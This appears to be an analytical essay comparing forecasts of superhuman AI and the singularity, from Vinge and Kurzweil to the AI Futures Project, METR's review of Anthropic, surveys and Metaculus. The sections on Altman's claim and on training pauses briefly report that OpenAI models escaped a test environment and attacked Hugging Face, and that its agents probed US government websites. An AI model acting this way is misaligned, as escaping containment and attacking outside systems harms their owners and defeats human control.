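Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years. In the abstract, Vinge wrote "within thirty years", meaning by 2023, which was too early. The 2030 limit is still four years away. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, but this is weak evidence of foresight, since most people in 1993 would have said the same.

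His range depended mainly on hardware. Most participants at the 1992 workshop he described expected computers to match the brain's raw power between 2002 and 2032.

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI for 2029 and the merger of people and machines for 2045, and neither date has passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, traces both dates to Kurzweil's 2005 book, and Kurzweil repeated them in 2024. In 2002 he also publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a strict version of the Turing test by 2029. In this version, judges hold long text conversations with the computer and several people and try to tell which is which.

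Kurzweil has rated his predictions as more accurate than outside reviewers have. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong gave his predictions for 2009 much lower marks, and in 2020 another group rated most of his predictions for 2019 as false.

In 2001 Ray Kurzweil predicted that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy as much computing as a human brain does, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A leading graphics card in 2023 cost about $1,600 and did about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly 1/400 of what he had predicted. If the computing that $1,000 buys doubled every year, it would reach his figure about nine years late. The gap is smaller for the less precise arithmetic that AI models often use. His 2029 date for human-level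 AI could still be right, because AI companies can spend far more than $1,000.

### Current forecasts

Some forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project, extrapolate trends, while others collect opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents its latest results. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and Metaculus lets anyone make a forecast on its website.

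AI companies and their staff give dates too. OpenAI has a target date, and in May 2026 The Decoder reported probabilities from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the company's own prediction.

In the table, a median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

| Event | Definition | Date | Who and when |
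|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | As above | Medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) | AI Futures Project, April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | As above | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Automated AI researcher | Does research under human supervision | March 2028, as a target | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Full recursive self-improvement | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 | Jack Clark, May 2026 |
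| "Powerful AI" | Beyond leading human experts in most fields | Early 2027 | Anthropic, discussed by Redwood Research |
| Top-expert AI | As above | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| "Weakly general" AI | One system passes tests of conversation, language, school mathematics and a video game | Median of August 2028 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
| General AI | Passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | Median of October 2032 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
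| Artificial general intelligence | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 |
| Human-level machine intelligence | Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median of 2047 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
| Singularity | People merge with machines | 2045 | Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 |

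OpenAI's date is a goal, and the company will judge for itself whether it has met that goal, as it did with its research intern. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards the goal. According to Scientific American, Clark wrote in October 2025 that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'", but seven months later he thought an AI would probably build its own successor by the end of 2028.

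The Redwood Research post argues that Anthropic's prediction is unlikely to come true. METR found in October 2026 that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, which leaves it very little time to overtake the leading experts by early 2027.

### Extrapolating a trend

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a forecast of how much AI speeds up programmers. A speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the rest doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is the speed-up today, *U* is the speed-up at which AI could replace every programmer, and *d* is the doubling time, then:

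time left = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that this gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain (the speed-up minus one) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table starts from August 2026 and shows how the automated coder's arrival date changes with the inputs.

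| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Time left | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 2 times | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 times | 10 months | 42 months | Early 2030 |

The forecasters derived the figures in the top row from polls of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1.2 comes from a METR study that METR thinks understated the gain, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The last row doubles Kokotajlo's doubling time. All four sets of inputs are defensible, but the resulting dates span almost three years.

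The group also extrapolated time horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company, and got similar dates from all three methods. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledged they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Many readers treated the title as a forecast, but in the forum discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one co-author explains that the story's timeline was close to what most of them considered the single most likely year, but earlier than their median estimates.

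Another commenter there points out that writing a story by repeatedly choosing the most likely next step tends to produce a date that is too early. Suppose five steps each have a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 24. The story would give every step 6 months and last two and a half years, but there is only an 8% chance that all five steps go that quickly. The most likely total, and also the median, is five and a half years.

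### The shift in November 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates earlier twice in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because time horizons had kept growing quickly with newer models. The August update changed little. In November, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

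The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching 1.7 by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast.

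They then tried several ways of turning this into a date for a superhuman AI researcher:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending staff estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of their full model that match METR's finding gives a median of February 2027.

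These dates are close together, but they all rely on evidence from one company. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of progress would matter so much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review. Her argument runs:

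1. AI progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from the computing power for their experiments. If both matter equally, researchers' work must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times.
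3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes a growing gain, perhaps tenfold by now.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. She writes that if such gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But anyone who doubts that AI has made researchers ten times as productive could use the same reasoning to conclude that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thought.

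Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. At 1.4, with the same 80% share, AI would be progressing only 1.3 times as fast. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't settle the question without the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

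Naam's main objection is the gap between AI's performance on benchmark tasks and on real work, which he finds is even wider at Google than at OpenAI. At Google, AI reaches an 80% success rate only on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes, 1/41 of the length extrapolated from benchmarks.

OpenAI's 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would be only 20 months behind the benchmark forecasts if progress on real tasks followed the same trend. Naam's evidence on growth is more damaging, because the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, the delay will keep increasing, though four months is a short period from which to identify a trend.

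Mowshowitz thinks the shift towards earlier dates is justified but that some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Surveys and crowds

Surveys don't rely on a single trend, but their results depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view. In the 2022 survey, both medians were later, at 2060 and 2164.

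Respondents may also know little about forecasting or the newest systems. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its panel answered in April and May, so the 2050 median doesn't reflect METR's review.

That median also applies only if artificial general intelligence arrives this century. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that, by 2100, most of its members will agree it has arrived. An expert who gives that 80% chance, and a median date of 2050 if it does arrive by 2100, is giving only a 40% chance of arrival by 2050.

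Metaculus forecasters can update their predictions whenever they like, and the site scores them once a question closes. In 2020 their median date for general AI was decades later than it is now. Forecasters can still share the same mistake, particularly when they read the same reports. Their dates also depend on each question's exact criteria. The question on "weakly general" AI uses a conversation test from a contest that no longer runs, so the forecast partly reflects when someone will hold that test. The question on general AI requires a robot to build a model car, which a system could still fail to do long after it had taken over AI research.

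Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that in another survey, 23 of 25 AI experts said in 2025 that automated AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a "severe and urgent" risk. The original study is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

This is strong agreement that an intelligence explosion could happen, but not that it is likely or when it would happen. Even if the 25 interviewees were a random sample, the share of all experts who agree could be from about 74% to 99%. People who accept an interview on this subject may also take the idea more seriously than their colleagues.

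### Altman's claim that the singularity has begun

On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Elon Musk also posted that the singularity had begun. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took Altman to mean that AI could now improve itself.

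In his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman described the singularity as a gradual change in which people get used to each new ability as it appears. He expected systems that produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and perhaps robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, according to Fortune (2025).

His claim does not meet Vinge's definition. Vinge called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity" and expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. In June 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had reported a date for superhuman intelligence that implies it had not yet arrived. In 2024, Altman had said that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", and 3,000 days is just over eight years.

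The best case for Altman's view rests on Vinge's idea of intelligence amplification, which includes people made superhuman by their computers as well as superhuman machines. Cotra compares a tenfold gain in productivity to researchers living through ten days for every day outside. This resembles what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast. But the evidence for such a gain is mostly staff opinion, and it covers work at only one company.

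Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied to Altman in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They take the singularity to require AI that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, and argue that today's models do neither. A model's weights don't change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make it more capable, people would have to select data and start another training run. Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that AI can "surpass" people in general, because it is far better than people at some tasks but fails at others that any child can do.

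They are right about AI as of July 2026, but their argument wouldn't rule out a singularity later. Vinge wrote about intelligent machines creating more intelligent ones, and a machine can do that without changing its own weights. The agents in A-Evolve-Training trained another model while their own weights stayed the same. People still start the training runs at AI companies, but a company could let an agent start them. The data doesn't have to come from people either, since the models in Absolute Zero wrote their own practice problems.

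The objection to ranking people and machines on one scale is reasonable, and it makes Vinge's definition hard to test. But Chalmers's version of the argument needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. An AI could fail at things a child can do and still be better than people at designing AI.

Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, doubts Altman's claim for another reason. He says an AI in the singularity would set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas OpenAI's models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. These criteria are useful for judging whether people have lost control, but a machine could also drive very rapid progress towards goals people had set.

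### Forecasts that assume full speed

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, but in 2026 companies did not always do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI also paused training of its latest models in September, after its agents probed US government websites.

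Short pauses at one company have little effect on these dates. A two-week pause delays that company by at most two weeks, or less if its researchers keep working on other things, and it doesn't delay competitors.

A slowdown across the industry would have a much larger effect. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher is 12 months away at the current pace. If every company halved its pace, it would be 24 months away. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, companies could instead delay it to about 20 months away by not using AI in their research, without pausing any training.

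Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. ETV Bharat points out that he called for the slowdown while METR was reviewing Anthropic's own acceleration. Vinge had expected slowdowns to fail because automation's military and economic advantages are so great that a country that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

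Slowdowns also make the forecasts harder to score. If companies slow down substantially and no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, Lifland and colleagues' forecast will not necessarily have been wrong, because it assumed no such slowdown. Metaculus forecasters predict when an event will actually happen, so they have to allow for pauses, new laws and wars. Part of the gap between Metaculus's 2032 date and the AI Futures Project's 2027 may come from this difference.
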